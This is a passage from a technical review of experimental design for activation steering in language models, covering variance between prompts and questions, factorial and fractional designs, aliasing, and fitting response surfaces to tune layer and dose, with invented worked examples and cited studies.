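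Each rate comes from the best layer and strength in a grid, chosen and measured on the same questions, so all six are probably too high. Ye and colleagues therefore repeated some comparisons with separate questions for choosing and testing the settings. Reading the last token of the prompt still beat averaging over the answer, by 0.198 in Llama, 0.281 in Gemma and 0.287 in Qwen, and none of the three uncertainty intervals extended below 0.147. This check did not include averaging over all prompt and answer tokens, which had slightly outperformed the last token of the prompt in Qwen.

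Their explanation is that, just before the model answers, its activations reflect what it is about to write, which is more useful for steering than information about what it has already written. They tested this on tasks such as giving a word's antonym, which are complete once the model has written the answer. On these tasks, vectors read just before the answer steered far better than vectors averaged over text that included the answer.

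The two studies' results differ most clearly on whether to read activations before the answer or at its end. Braun and colleagues found little difference, whereas Ye and colleagues found success rates of 0.476 and 0.248 for the two positions. However, Braun's group used single-letter or single-word answers and tested on multiple choice, while Ye's group used full responses and scored free text. Researchers who steer free text should compare several combinations of text and readout before choosing one.

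### How much the vector's direction varies

In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured separately how instructions and questions affect the vector. They studied 20 concepts, such as sycophancy, hedging and nautical language, in three models with 2, 27 and 70 billion parameters. For each concept, a language model wrote 100 questions and five pairs of instructions, with one instruction in each pair to show the behaviour and one opposing it. Combining every pair with every question gives 500 difference vectors at each layer.

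They scaled each difference to length one and applied a two-way analysis of variance, which divides the total variation among the 500 vectors into three parts. Write u for one difference, ū for the mean of all 500, ūₚ for the mean of prompt pair p over the questions, and ū_q for the mean of question q over the prompt pairs. The three parts are:

- Prompt pairs: 100 · Σₚ ‖ūₚ − ū‖²
- Questions: 5 · Σ_q ‖ū_q − ū‖²
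- Interaction: Σ ‖u − ūₚ − ū_q + ū‖², summed over all 500 combinations

Averaged over concepts, layers and models, questions accounted for 42% of the variation and prompt pairs for 16%. The other 42% was the interaction, which is the variation specific to one combination of prompt pair and question, including noise. The share for questions ranged from 38% in Gemma 3 27B to 46% in Llama 3.3 70B.

All three figures, including the 42% for questions, are shares of the variation in the vector's direction, not in the steered model's behaviour. Two vectors can point in very different directions and have similar effects, as the vectors from Braun's prompt types did. Robertson and colleagues also steered eight concepts in Gemma 3 27B along the main direction in which the questions differed. This direction was almost at right angles to the ordinary steering vector, and using it reduced their score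 by 18.8 points. The score is the average of a concept rating and a coherence rating, from 0 to 100.

Prompt pairs account for a share of only 0.16 of the variation among single differences, but for about 90% of the remaining uncertainty in the steering vector, because the vector averages over only five of them. Adjusting the shares for the number of levels gives variances of roughly 19 for prompt pairs, 31 for questions and 51 for the interaction, in arbitrary units. Averaging divides these by 5, 100 and 500. Using 20 prompt pairs with 25 questions each would require the same 500 combinations and reduce the vector's total variance by almost half.

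This may or may not improve steering. For the same eight concepts, giving less weight to inconsistent prompt pairs changed the score by 0.1 points on average, and dropping the most inconsistent pair lowered it by 0.7. Neither test shows what would happen with five new pairs.

Robertson's group also defines a measure called granularity, which shows whether a concept's direction changes from question to question:

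granularity = γ / A

A is the average cosine between all pairs of difference vectors at a layer, and γ is the average cosine between those that share a question. Granularity is reported as the mean of γ/A over all layers. If γ is 0.6 and A is 0.5, granularity is 1.2, which means that different prompt pairs give fairly similar directions for any one question, but those directions differ between questions. A value near 1 means that sharing a question has little effect on how similar the vectors are. Values below 1 are possible because vectors that share a question always come from different prompt pairs, while about a fifth of the others share a prompt pair. In Gemma 3 27B, granularity ranged from 0.73 for hallucination to 1.18 for references to books and other media.

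A team can calculate granularity before steering the model. Across the 60 combinations of model and concept, granularity had a rank correlation of −0.46 with the best score the group found, and concepts with high granularity also took longer to search. A correlation of this size makes high granularity a useful warning sign, but the team still has to steer the model to learn how well a particular concept works.

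### How much the measured effect varies

Tan, Chanin and colleagues published the first broad study of variation in behaviour, *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, in 2024. They steered two models on 40 datasets, with coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a line to the logit difference between the two answers. They call the slope of this line steerability, and a positive slope means steering works as intended.

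The slope varied widely between questions about the same behaviour. In several datasets, it was negative for almost half of the questions, meaning that steering toward the behaviour made the matching answer to those questions less likely. Braun and colleagues later found the same effect in about a third of questions overall, and in 3% to 50% of the questions in individual datasets. Part of the variation in Tan's study depended on whether the matching answer was A or B, or Yes or No, even though the construction sets contained equal numbers of each.

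Tan's group also tested whether vectors built from plain prompts still worked when the system or user message included an instruction encouraging or discouraging the behaviour. The rank correlation between datasets' steerability with and without these instructions was 0.891 for Llama-2-7B and 0.694 for Qwen-1.5-14B, so the same behaviours tended to remain the easiest to steer. Steerability fell on average, however, especially in Qwen. The rank correlation doesn't capture this fall, since halving every effect would leave the ranking unchanged.

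Such instructions are a harsher test than ordinary rewording. Measuring the effect of ordinary rewording requires several interchangeable templates. A template is the wording around a question, such as the system prompt and the sentence that introduces the question.

### Dividing the budget between templates and questions

Suppose the experimenter tests P templates with the same Q questions, so that every template appears with every question. The variance of the mean response is

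template variance/P + question variance/Q + remainder/(PQ)

The template variance measures how much the average response differs between templates, and the question variance measures how much it differs between questions. The remainder covers effects specific to one combination of template and question, and the randomness of generation. Adding questions reduces the question and remainder terms but leaves the template term unchanged.

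In the invented example, let the response be the gain at layer 16 and a dose of 0.20. For each combination of template and question, the team subtracts the unsteered model's score from the steered model's, with 100 for an answer that admits uncertainty and 0 for one that doesn't. Suppose the template variance is 9, the question variance 400 and the remainder 900. The table shows five ways to use 1,000 steered generations:

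| Templates | Questions | Template term | Question term | Remainder term | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 9.00 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 500 | 4.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 200 | 1.80 | 2.00 | 0.90 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.90 | 4.00 | 0.90 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.45 | 8.00 | 0.90 | 3.1 |

Using five templates with 200 questions reduces the standard error from about 3.2 points to 2.2 without more generations. Adding more templates leaves too few questions, so the error rises again. For N generations, the best number of templates is about √(N × template variance / question variance), which is 4.7 here.

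A team that used only one template would also underestimate its error. Its standard error would include only the variation between questions, giving √(1,300/1,000), or 1.1 points, when the true figure for a new template is 3.2. Its 95% interval would contain the average over all templates only about half the time. Adding questions would make that happen even less often, because the interval would shrink while the error from the template stayed the same. Messing found this pattern in simulations and in data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. In Messing's safety and political ideology data, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

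If questions are plentiful, the team can use different ones with each template. Dividing 1,000 different questions among five templates gives a variance of 9/5 + 400/1,000 + 900/1,000 = 3.1, and a standard error of 1.8 points. Reusing questions across templates is worthwhile when questions are scarce, or when the team needs to estimate the three variances separately.

A pilot with repeated questions supplies those estimates. The team calculates three mean squares: M_T is Q times the variance among the template means, M_Q is P times the variance among the question means, and M_R is the sum of squares left over, divided by (P − 1)(Q − 1). Then:

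- remainder = M_R
- template variance = (M_T − M_R)/Q
- question variance = (M_Q − M_R)/P

With five templates and 200 questions, mean squares of 2,700, 2,900 and 900 would yield the variances of 9, 400 and 900. Five templates allow only a rough estimate of the template variance, and that estimate can be negative when the true value is small. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026), which uses a larger crossed design, reports negative estimates as zero. Its design had only one observation per combination, so it could not separate the most specific interaction from random error. Separating them requires repeated generations for at least some combinations.

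The pilot may show that templates hardly matter. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompt wordings, and the three terms involving prompts contributed 2.7% of the variance of the mean. In the safety data, prompt wording on its own contributed less than 0.5%, while the choice of judge model contributed 43.8%. Neither experiment involved steering, so a steering study should measure these variances for its own outcome, using more than one judge if a model does the scoring.

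Repeating every prompt is usually a poor use of the available generations, because it reduces only the error from randomness in generation. On MMLU, running every prompt three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of using the pilot to decide how many questions, wordings and repeats to run.

The formula still leaves out variation from the construction prompts, since all 1,000 answers come from one steering vector. This is correct if the claim is about that vector, but if the claim is that the method works for this behaviour, the error bar must also include the variance between vectors built from new construction sets. Extra evaluation prompts can't reduce this variance. The team can estimate it by resampling its 200 construction examples with replacement several times, recomputing the vector each time and measuring each vector's gain on the same selection questions and templates. If the construction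 set combines several instructions with several questions, as Robertson's does, the team should resample both.

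## Testing layer, coefficient and prompts together in a factorial design

Once a team knows how much its measurements vary between prompts, it can compare settings using a factorial design. The team picks a few levels of each factor and runs their combinations.

Suppose a second team also wants to make a model admit uncertainty more often, but its model is different and has 32 layers. The team compares layer 12 with layer 22, a relative dose of 0.08 with 0.20, and vectors built from 40 pairs of construction prompts with vectors built from 250. Two levels of each of three factors make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 settings, and the team tests each setting on the same 200 selection questions. The unsteered model admits uncertainty on 30% of these questions. The table gives each setting's gain over that rate in percentage points.

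| Setting | Layer | Relative dose | Construction pairs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.08 | 40 | 4 |
| 2 | 22 | 0.08 | 40 | 6 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.20 | 40 | 20 |
| 4 | 22 | 0.20 | 40 | 2 |
| 5 | 12 | 0.08 | 250 | 6 |
| 6 | 22 | 0.08 | 250 | 8 |
| 7 | 12 | 0.20 | 250 | 26 |
| 8 | 22 | 0.20 | 250 | 4 |

### Calculating main effects and interactions

The main effect of a factor is the mean gain at its higher level minus the mean gain at its lower level:

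- Layer: (6 + 2 + 8 + 4)/4 − (4 + 20 + 6 + 26)/4 = 5 − 14 = −9
- Dose: (20 + 2 + 26 + 4)/4 − (4 + 6 + 6 + 8)/4 = 13 − 6 = +7
- Construction set: (6 + 8 + 26 + 4)/4 − (4 + 6 + 20 + 2)/4 = 11 − 8 = +3

The interaction between layer and dose is half the difference between the effect of dose at layer 22 and its effect at layer 12. The effect of dose is (20 + 26)/2 − (4 + 6)/2 = +18 at layer 12 and (2 + 4)/2 − (6 + 8)/2 = −4 at layer 22, so the interaction is (−4 − 18)/2 = −11.

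The statistician Frank Yates introduced the convention of halving the difference in the 1930s. Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues (2026), in *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions*, give his two reasons: halving gives main effects and interactions the same standard error, and it lets the experimenter recover the separate effects by adding the interaction to the main effect or subtracting it. The effect of dose is 7 − (−11) = 18 at layer 12 and 7 + (−11) = −4 at layer 22. By this convention, the interaction in the detector experiment by Deshpande and colleagues is about 0.095, half the difference of 0.19 between the two changes.

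The other interactions are small:

- Layer × set: the larger set adds 4 points at layer 12 and 2 at layer 22, so the interaction is (2 − 4)/2 = −1.
- Dose × set: the larger set adds 2 points at the low dose and 4 at the high dose, so the interaction is (4 − 2)/2 = +1.
- Layer × dose × set: the layer × dose interaction is (−4 − 16)/2 = −10 with 40 pairs and (−4 − 20)/2 = −12 with 250, and half the difference is −1.

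The main effect of dose, +7, therefore describes neither layer well. The larger construction set helps in all four comparisons, by 2 to 6 points, so its average of +3 is more informative.

### Why changing one factor at a time fails

Suppose the team had instead started at layer 22, a dose of 0.08 and 40 pairs, where the gain is 6. Moving to layer 12 lowers the gain to 4, so the team returns to layer 22. Raising the dose lowers the gain to 2, so the team restores the low dose. Using 250 pairs raises the gain to 8, so the team keeps that change. If the team tries the other layer or dose again, the gain falls to 6 or 4. The search therefore stops at a gain of 8, whatever the order of the tests, although the best setting has a gain of 26.

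To reach 26, the team must change layer and dose together. The three separate changes from the starting point, −2, −4 and +2, predict a gain of only 2 at that setting. A search that started at layer 12 with the same dose and set would have reached 26 only if it raised the dose before testing the other layer. If it tested the layer first, it would have moved to layer 22 and again stopped at 8. The outcome therefore depends on the starting point and the order of the tests, both of which the team may have chosen arbitrarily.

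Published steering studies often choose a layer first and then tune the coefficient at that layer. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) scanned the layers with coefficients from −1 to +1, selected the layer with the widest range of effects, and then tuned the coefficient only there. Raj used a safer two-stage search. He scanned every layer at −1 and +1, then crossed the nine layers around the best one with nine coefficients, including zero. He could therefore compare neighbouring layers at every coefficient, but layers outside that window were tested only at −1 and +1.

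The factorial design also uses the data more efficiently. In the example, each main effect compares 800 of the 1,600 steered answers with the other 800. Changing one factor at a time with the same comparison sizes would need 800 answers at the starting setting and 800 at each of three changed settings, for a total of 3,200. In a simulation from *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), a factorial design gave confidence intervals about 33% narrower than one-at-a-time testing, with slightly fewer runs.

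Another reason, which Walwyn and colleagues attribute to the statistician Ronald Fisher, is that a conclusion about one ingredient has wider support if the experiment also varied the others. The team in the example knows that 250 pairs helped at two layers and two doses.

Some clinical trialists use factorial designs only for treatments they expect not to interact, because they want two answers from one trial of the usual size. Fisher and Yates recommended these designs whether or not interactions were likely. Interactions do affect the sample size needed, however. If layer and dose interact, the team needs to estimate the effect of dose separately at each layer. With two layers, each estimate uses half the data, so its standard error is √2 times that of the main effect.

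### How layer and strength interact in real models

In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), Jeong, Lee and colleagues steered a model to write more like a human user and less like an assistant. They crossed layers 1 to 31 with relative doses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and generated 100 requests per setting. A judge model scored the requests from 1 to 5 for how closely they resembled a real user's.

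The strong steering effects were concentrated in layers 11 to 13. At layer 11, a dose of 0.3 scored 3.76, compared with 1.51 for the unsteered model. Averaging over layers makes the effect look weak, with scores of 1.62, 1.78 and 2.01 at the three doses. The group scaled each added vector to the activation's length, so differences in activation length can't explain why the effect varied by layer.

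Such differences may explain part of the pattern in other studies. *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for making a model answer in a chosen language, reports that early layers need only low strengths while later layers need higher ones. Its difference-in-means vectors have the same length at every layer, so the relative dose probably varied. *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (2024) crossed 14 coefficients with eight layers. To increase short-sighted answers, the researchers selected a coefficient of 10 at layer 10 but only 2 at layer 15.

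A factorial design can also show that a change helps by itself but hurts on average across the other factors' settings. In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) gave five models 164 programming problems under all 27 combinations of three output formats, three personas and three degrees of urgency. Asking GPT-4o-mini for JSON raised its success rate from 73.8% to 79.3% when the prompt had no persona or urgency. But averaged over all personas and degrees of urgency, its success rate was 75.4% with JSON and 78.1% with no required format.

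Their interaction measure subtracts the sum of the separate changes from the combined score. In the worst case, GPT-4o-mini scored 73.2%, while the separate changes predicted 85.4%. They call this 12.2-point shortfall a three-way interaction, but it also includes the pairwise interactions. The same calculation in the invented example gives 26 − 2 = 24, although the three-way interaction there is only −1.

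Errors in the baseline also count twice in this measure, because the prediction is the sum of the three single-change scores minus twice the baseline. A baseline 2 points too low would make all eight of a model's shortfalls 4 points too large. In the steering example, an error in the unsteered score shifts all eight gains equally, so it cancels out of every main effect and interaction.

### Choosing the levels with a pilot

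The levels should be far enough apart to produce a visible difference, but the highest dose must leave the text usable. A short pilot on a few selection questions can show the dose at which the text becomes unusable.

In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) studied three models that generate both text and images, and tested whether a vector built from one medium could steer the other. They used a pilot to plan a large crossed grid. The table shows their grid for text.

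| Model | Single layers | Ranges of layers | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAR (36 layers) | 9, 18, 27 | 7–10, 16–19, 25–28 | −100 to 100 in steps of 20 |
| Emu3.5 (64 layers) | 16, 32, 48 | 12–19, 28–35, 44–51 | −25 to 25 in steps of 5 |
| Liquid (28 layers) | 7, 14, 21 | 5–8, 12–15, 19–22 | −25 to 25 in steps of 5 |

They also steered all layers at once, which brought the number of layer choices to seven, and tested each choice with ten non-zero coefficients. Every setting used the same 20 prompts for a given concept. With eight concepts and two sources of vectors, this required 7 × 10 × 20 × 8 × 2 = 22,400 steered texts per model.

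The pilot tested a fine range of coefficients on a few prompts, and the group set the limits so that the strongest one or two coefficients on each side produced broken output. But they ran the pilot only at the middle range of layers, then used the same coefficients for all seven layer choices. A coefficient that suits four middle layers may be too weak for a single late layer or too strong for all layers together. Riedler and colleagues reduced the second problem by dividing the coefficient by the number of layers steered. Running a pilot at each layer choice would address both problems.

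In a two-level design, one broken setting can distort every effect. Suppose all the answers at setting 7 had collapsed into repetition. If the team counted them as failures, the gain there would be −30 instead of 26, and every main effect and interaction would change by 56/4 = 14 points. The effect of layer would become +5, dose −7, construction set −11 and layer × dose +3. Layer 22, the lower dose and the smaller set would then appear better.

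Leaving out the broken setting only partly fixes the problem, because layer 12 would then have a mean gain of 10 from three settings, only one of them at the high dose, and the comparison with layer 22 would partly reflect dose. The team should test the strongest combination at each layer during the pilot. If one of these combinations still collapses in the main experiment, the team can lower the upper dose and rerun all the high-dose settings.

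Two levels can also miss a peak between them. In Zeng's experiment, averaged over the three models, text steering at the middle layers worked best at about 0.4 of the coefficient range, which corresponds to a coefficient of about 40 in UniAR. Someone who tested only 20 and 80 could find similar effects at both and conclude that strength hardly matters.

The team can test an intermediate dose to check whether the gain changes linearly with dose. At layer 12 with 250 pairs, a straight line between the two doses predicts a gain of (6 + 26)/2 = 16 at a dose of 0.14. A measured gain of 24 would suggest that the relationship is curved, and the team would need to test more doses to locate the peak.

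The same check doesn't work for layers, because they aren't a smooth scale. The gain at layer 17 need not lie between those at layers 12 and 22. The effect of −9 compares only these two layers and doesn't imply a loss of 0.9 points per layer. Jeong's strongest effects came from a band of only three layers, which a design using layers 8 and 22 would have missed. If the team knows little about the model, it should include more than two layers in the design or first scan the layers at more than one dose.

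### Using the same prompts in every setting

Some questions are much easier to steer than others. If each setting were tested on different questions, one could look better just because it got easier questions. Running every setting on the same questions removes this difference from the comparison. Statisticians call this blocking, and each question is a block.

Results from Jadhav and colleagues show how much pairing can help. GPT-4o-mini solved 82.9% of the problems with only the most urgent wording added to the prompt, and 73.2% with the worst combination of three constraints. The reported odds ratio of 3.67 implies that 22 problems were solved only with the first prompt and six only with the second, while the other 136 had the same outcome with both. The standard error of the difference is about 3.1 points with this pairing and would be about 4.5 with separate sets of problems, so an unpaired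 comparison would need about twice as many problems for the same precision. Jadhav and colleagues report a p-value of 0.004, which is too low because they chose to compare the best single constraint with the worst combination after seeing the results.

The unsteered model should answer the same questions with the same decoding settings. In Zeng's study, the judge compared each steered output with the unsteered output for the same prompt, in random order, and did not see the layer or coefficient.

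If decoding is random, the team should also generate repeated answers with new random seeds to measure this randomness. Repeating a subset of the questions is enough. With greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token, repeats are unnecessary because they should produce the same text.

If the team draws only one construction set of 40 pairs and one of 250, the effect of +3 could come from the particular pairs in each set rather than from their number. Drawing two sets of each size and crossing them with layer and dose makes 16 settings and shows whether the larger sets consistently do better. The team should also recalculate the coefficient for each vector to keep the relative dose the same.

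### Analysing yes-or-no outcomes

The simple averages above show the pattern, but standard errors require a model that accounts for the repeated questions. *How Seemingly Inconsequential Design Choices Dictate Performance of LLMs in Pathology* (2026) describes a factorial experiment that reused the same microscope slides across settings. Because analysis of variance assumes independent observations, the researchers used it to compare the importance of factors, not to test statistical significance.

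For a yes-or-no outcome, the team can use a logistic model with an effect for each question:

log(p/(1 − p)) = a + uᵢ + s · (b + b_L·x_L + b_D·x_D + b_S·x_S + b_LD·x_L·x_D + …)

Here p is the probability that the answer to question i expresses uncertainty, and uᵢ measures how readily that question produces such an answer. The variable s is 1 for steered answers and 0 for unsteered ones. Each x is −1 at its factor's lower level and +1 at the higher level. The remaining terms are the other interactions. Each main effect or interaction on this scale is twice its coefficient.

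The left-hand side is the log-odds, which has no upper or lower limit. The limits on percentages can create apparent interactions. The reasoning model o3-mini solved 59.8% of Jadhav's problems with no constraints, and single constraints added 20 to 30 points each. Adding three such gains can predict a success rate above 100%, so any shortfall from that prediction is partly inevitable. Jadhav's group excluded this model from the interaction analysis.

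In the invented example, layer and dose interact on both scales. If we ignore the question effects, raising the dose multiplies the odds of admitting uncertainty by about 2.1 at layer 12 and by 0.84 at layer 22.

*A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) analyzes steering similarly, with an effect for each stimulus for continuous responses and logistic regression for binary ones. Even with the question effect uᵢ, the model assumes that steering shifts the log-odds equally for every question. Tan and colleagues found that steering often had opposite effects on different questions, so the model should also let the effect of steering vary by question. Alternatively, the team can calculate intervals by resampling questions, keeping all the answers to each one together.

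### Running only a fraction of the combinations

A full two-level design doubles in size with every added factor, reaching 32 settings for five factors and 256 for eight. A fractional factorial design reduces the cost by running a balanced selection. The saving has a price, which the invented example makes visible. Suppose the team runs only settings 2, 3, 5 and 8, so that each level of each factor appears twice:

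- Layer: (6 + 4)/2 − (20 + 6)/2 = −8
- Dose: (20 + 4)/2 − (6 + 6)/2 = +6
- Construction set: (6 + 4)/2 − (6 + 20)/2 = −8

The estimates for layer and dose are close to the full results of −9 and +7. But the larger construction set appears to subtract 8 points, when it really adds 3. In these four settings, the team uses 250 pairs only when layer and dose are both at their lower levels or both at their higher levels. The comparison between set sizes therefore also measures the layer × dose interaction, and the estimate is the sum of the two effects, 3 + (−11) = −8.

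This mixing of effects is called aliasing, and *Design of Experiments for Screening* (2015) explains how to find the aliases. With levels coded as −1 and +1, the product of layer, dose and set (L × D × S, or LDS) is +1 in all four settings. Multiplying any effect by LDS and cancelling letters that appear twice gives its alias, so the alias of S is LD, the interaction between layer and dose. *Causal Inference for Multiple Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs* (2019) notes that half of a three-factor design is an efficient way to estimate main effects if the pairwise interactions are negligible. In steering, layer and dose can interact strongly, so this half is a poor choice.

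Larger designs can avoid the worst aliases. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) tested five changes to a small language model: an attention gate (G), the Muon optimiser (M), extra normalisation (S), expert layers (E) and a hybrid attention design (H). Sengupta trained the 16 of the 32 combinations in which the product GMSEH was +1, each with two random seeds. The response was the loss on held-out text, so negative effects are improvements. The table gives the five main effects and the three largest pairwise estimates.

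| Effect | Alias | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | GMSH | −0.0964 | −0.1001 | −0.0983 |
| M | GSEH | −0.0486 | −0.0526 | −0.0506 |
| H | GMSE | −0.0369 | −0.0361 | −0.0365 |
| S | GMEH | −0.0190 | −0.0198 | −0.0194 |
| G | MSEH | +0.0021 | +0.0015 | +0.0018 |
| M × H | GSE | +0.0106 | +0.0139 | +0.0122 |
| G × M | SEH | +0.0108 | +0.0124 | +0.0116 |
| S × E | GMH | −0.0124 | −0.0099 | −0.0111 |

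This design separates the main effects and pairwise interactions from one another, but it can't separate a main effect from its four-way alias or a pairwise interaction from its three-way alias. The estimate of +0.0116 for G × M could come entirely from the S × E × H interaction. Two large aliased effects with opposite signs could also cancel, leaving a small estimate.

The second seed repeats the same 16 combinations, so it helps estimate the noise but doesn't reduce this ambiguity. With one seed, the model has 16 coefficients for 16 results, leaving no spare results for estimating random variation. Sengupta first estimated the noise from the spread of the effects, assuming that most are near zero. This gave a standard deviation of about 0.020 between runs, while the repeated runs gave 0.0036. Only E, M and H stood out when judged against the larger figure, but S and six pairwise estimates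 also stood out against the smaller one.

One extra run tests whether the higher-order effects are negligible. Sengupta also trained the model with all five changes switched off, a combination not among the 16, and found that adding only the gate reduced the loss by 0.019. If only main effects and pairwise interactions mattered, the predicted change would be the effect of G minus its four interactions. The first seed's estimates give 0.0021 − (0.0108 − 0.0063 − 0.0073 + 0.0042) = +0.0007. The observed change differs from this prediction by about 0.02, nearly four times the typical run noise of 0.005. Some interactions among three or more changes are therefore probably too large to ignore, and the pairwise estimates need caution.

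Sengupta could have used the same 32 training runs to test all 32 combinations once each. This would have removed the aliasing but left no repeated runs. A team that doesn't have enough runs to both test every combination and repeat some of them has to decide whether aliasing or unmeasured noise is the greater risk.

### When runs go missing

An irregular selection of settings can handle factors with different numbers of levels, but its ability to estimate interactions depends on which runs finish. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) studied systems that search a collection of documents before answering. Eight factors with two to five levels each made 30,720 combinations. An algorithm chose 242 of these to estimate a 232-parameter model as precisely as possible. The model had one intercept, 22 parameters for main effects and 209 for pairwise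 interactions.

The group completed 167 runs after dropping one costly level and losing 12 runs to technical failures. The main-effect estimates remained precise, with 99.3% of the efficiency of the matching planned design. But some combinations of levels appeared only once and others seven times, so some interaction estimates were less precise than others. Even without the dropped level, the model with all 28 pairwise interactions has 212 parameters, more than 167 runs can estimate. The group could therefore examine individual pairs of factors but could not run the planned joint test of all 28.

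Levy and colleagues' three best separate improvements in retrieval predicted a combined gain of 47%, but the full system that included them gained 17%. This shows that the separate gains don't add up, but not which interactions are responsible.

### Fractional designs for steering

Searches of the preprint server arXiv for fractional, Taguchi, Plackett–Burman and other factorial designs found no steering study that used a formal fractional design, though one may exist elsewhere. Published studies that test combinations use full grids or reduce the work in other ways. Liu and colleagues crossed every layer with a grid of coefficients, using 400 test questions per setting. Robertson and colleagues applied a formal analysis of variance to a full crossing of instructions and questions, but their analysis concerned the steering vector's direction. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) uses activation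 geometry to choose a few layers, which cuts the search from 110 steered runs to 5 or 15.

With three factors, a steering team should usually run all eight settings, because running only four could confuse a main effect with the layer × dose interaction. The team can add a fourth factor and still run eight settings without this problem, but some interactions will then be mixed with each other. If the fourth factor is the token at which the team reads the activations, the layer × dose interaction can't be separated from the set size × token interaction.

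Sengupta's design becomes more attractive when there is a fifth factor, such as the type of construction prompt. With its 16 settings, the team can estimate the layer × dose interaction separately from every main effect and every other pairwise interaction. At 200 questions per setting, the team would need 3,200 steered answers instead of the 6,400 needed for the full design. If a three-way interaction then seems plausible, the team can complete the full design by running the other 16 settings on the same questions.

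## Fitting dose curves and response surfaces

The best of the eight settings in the factorial experiment was layer 12 at a dose of 0.20 with 250 construction pairs, which gained 26 points. A better setting may lie between the tested levels or slightly beyond them. To find it, the team needs at least three levels of each factor and an equation that allows for curvature.

A response surface is an equation that predicts the response from the settings. The usual choice is a second-order surface, which for two factors has six coefficients:

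gain = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₁₁x₁² + b₂₂x₂² + b₁₂x₁x₂

The squared terms describe curvature, and the last term describes the interaction. Each x is a coded factor, shifted and rescaled so that its low, middle and high levels become −1, 0 and 1. This makes the coefficients for layer and dose comparable.

### Finding the peak

The team runs a new experiment centered on layer 14 and a dose of 0.20, using the same 250 construction pairs and 200 selection questions. The coded factors are x₁ = (layer − 14)/4 and x₂ = (dose − 0.20)/0.08. The team runs the middle setting three times with different random seeds. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

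| Layer | Dose 0.12 | Dose 0.20 | Dose 0.28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.5 | 23 | 22.5 |
| 14 | 19 | 27, 28, 29 | 25 |
| 18 | 21.5 | 25 | 19.5 |

Least squares, which minimises the squared differences between the measured and fitted gains, gives:

gain = 28 + 2x₁ + 3x₂ − 4x₁² − 6x₂² − 4x₁x₂

Three of these coefficients are easy to check by hand. The mean gain is 22 at layer 18 and 18 at layer 10. Half the difference is 2, which is the coefficient of x₁. The same calculation for dose gives 3. Raising the dose from 0.12 to 0.28 adds 14 points at layer 10 and subtracts 2 at layer 18. By Yates's convention, the interaction is half the difference between these two effects, or −8, and its coefficient is half of that, −4.

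At the peak, a small change in either factor leaves the gain the same, so both slopes are zero:

- 2 − 8x₁ − 4x₂ = 0
- 3 − 4x₁ − 12x₂ = 0

The solution is x₁ = 0.15 and x₂ = 0.20, which corresponds to layer 14.6 and a dose of 0.216, with a gain of 28.45. Since layers are whole numbers, the team finds the best dose for each of the two nearest layers. Layer 15 reaches 28.42 at a dose of 0.213, and layer 14 reaches 28.38 at 0.22. The three runs at the middle setting differed by up to 2 points, so the 0.04-point difference between the two layers is negligible.

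The surface is also fairly flat near its peak. At layer 14, every dose from 0.19 to 0.25 has a fitted gain within a point of the peak, so if stronger steering harms the model's other abilities, the team could choose a dose near 0.19 and lose very little of the gain.

A point where every slope is zero may not be a peak. NIST's *Response surface designs*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, illustrates a peak, a hillside, a rising ridge and a saddle, which rises in some directions and falls in others. With two factors, the surface has a peak if b₁₁ is negative and 4b₁₁b₂₂ is greater than b₁₂². Here b₁₁ is negative, 4b₁₁b₂₂ = 4 × (−4) × (−6) = 96 and b₁₂² = (−4)² = 16, so the surface has a peak.

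The repeated runs also allow a rough check of the equation. Fitting six coefficients to nine settings leaves three degrees of freedom. The squared distances between the mean gains and the surface add up to 3, or 1 per degree of freedom, which equals the variance of the three repeated runs. The surface therefore misses the data by no more than random generation would explain. With only three repeats, however, the ratio of these two values would have to exceed about 19 to be significant at the 5% level, so the check would detect only a severe misfit.

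### Which settings to run

The experiment above is a central composite design, which combines the corners of a factorial design, a centre point (usually repeated), and star points that each move one factor away from the centre.

The team could have started with the corners and the centre. In *CentralCompositeDesigns*, the documentation of a statistics package, Groemping recommends adding the star points only if the first results suggest that curvature matters. In the example, the four corners average 18 points and the centre averages 28. The difference of −10 is the sum of the coefficients on the two squared terms, −4 and −6. The corners and centre alone can't separate these coefficients, because −10 and 0 would give the same difference. Coefficients of +5 and −5 would give no difference, so the team could miss a saddle.

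If the first results seem to follow a steady slope, the team is probably still far from the peak. NIST's *Optimization Designs* suggests that a flat, tilted surface fits well enough there, but that the model needs curvature near the peak. The team can use a few runs to follow the slope, then build the full design where results stop improving.

MathWorks' *Response Surface Designs*, part of the documentation for MATLAB, describes three placements of the star points:

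- **Circumscribed:** the star points lie outside the range of the corners. With two factors, the usual distance is 1.414 from the centre. All settings at the same distance from the centre then have equally precise predictions, a property known as rotatability.
- **Inscribed:** the same pattern shrinks until the star points lie at the limits of the range.
- **Face-centred:** the star points lie at −1 and 1, so each factor has only three levels.

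A circumscribed design would require layers 8.3 and 19.7, which don't exist, and a dose of 0.31, which might make the text incoherent. The face-centred design avoids both problems, and with two factors it is the same as a three-by-three grid.

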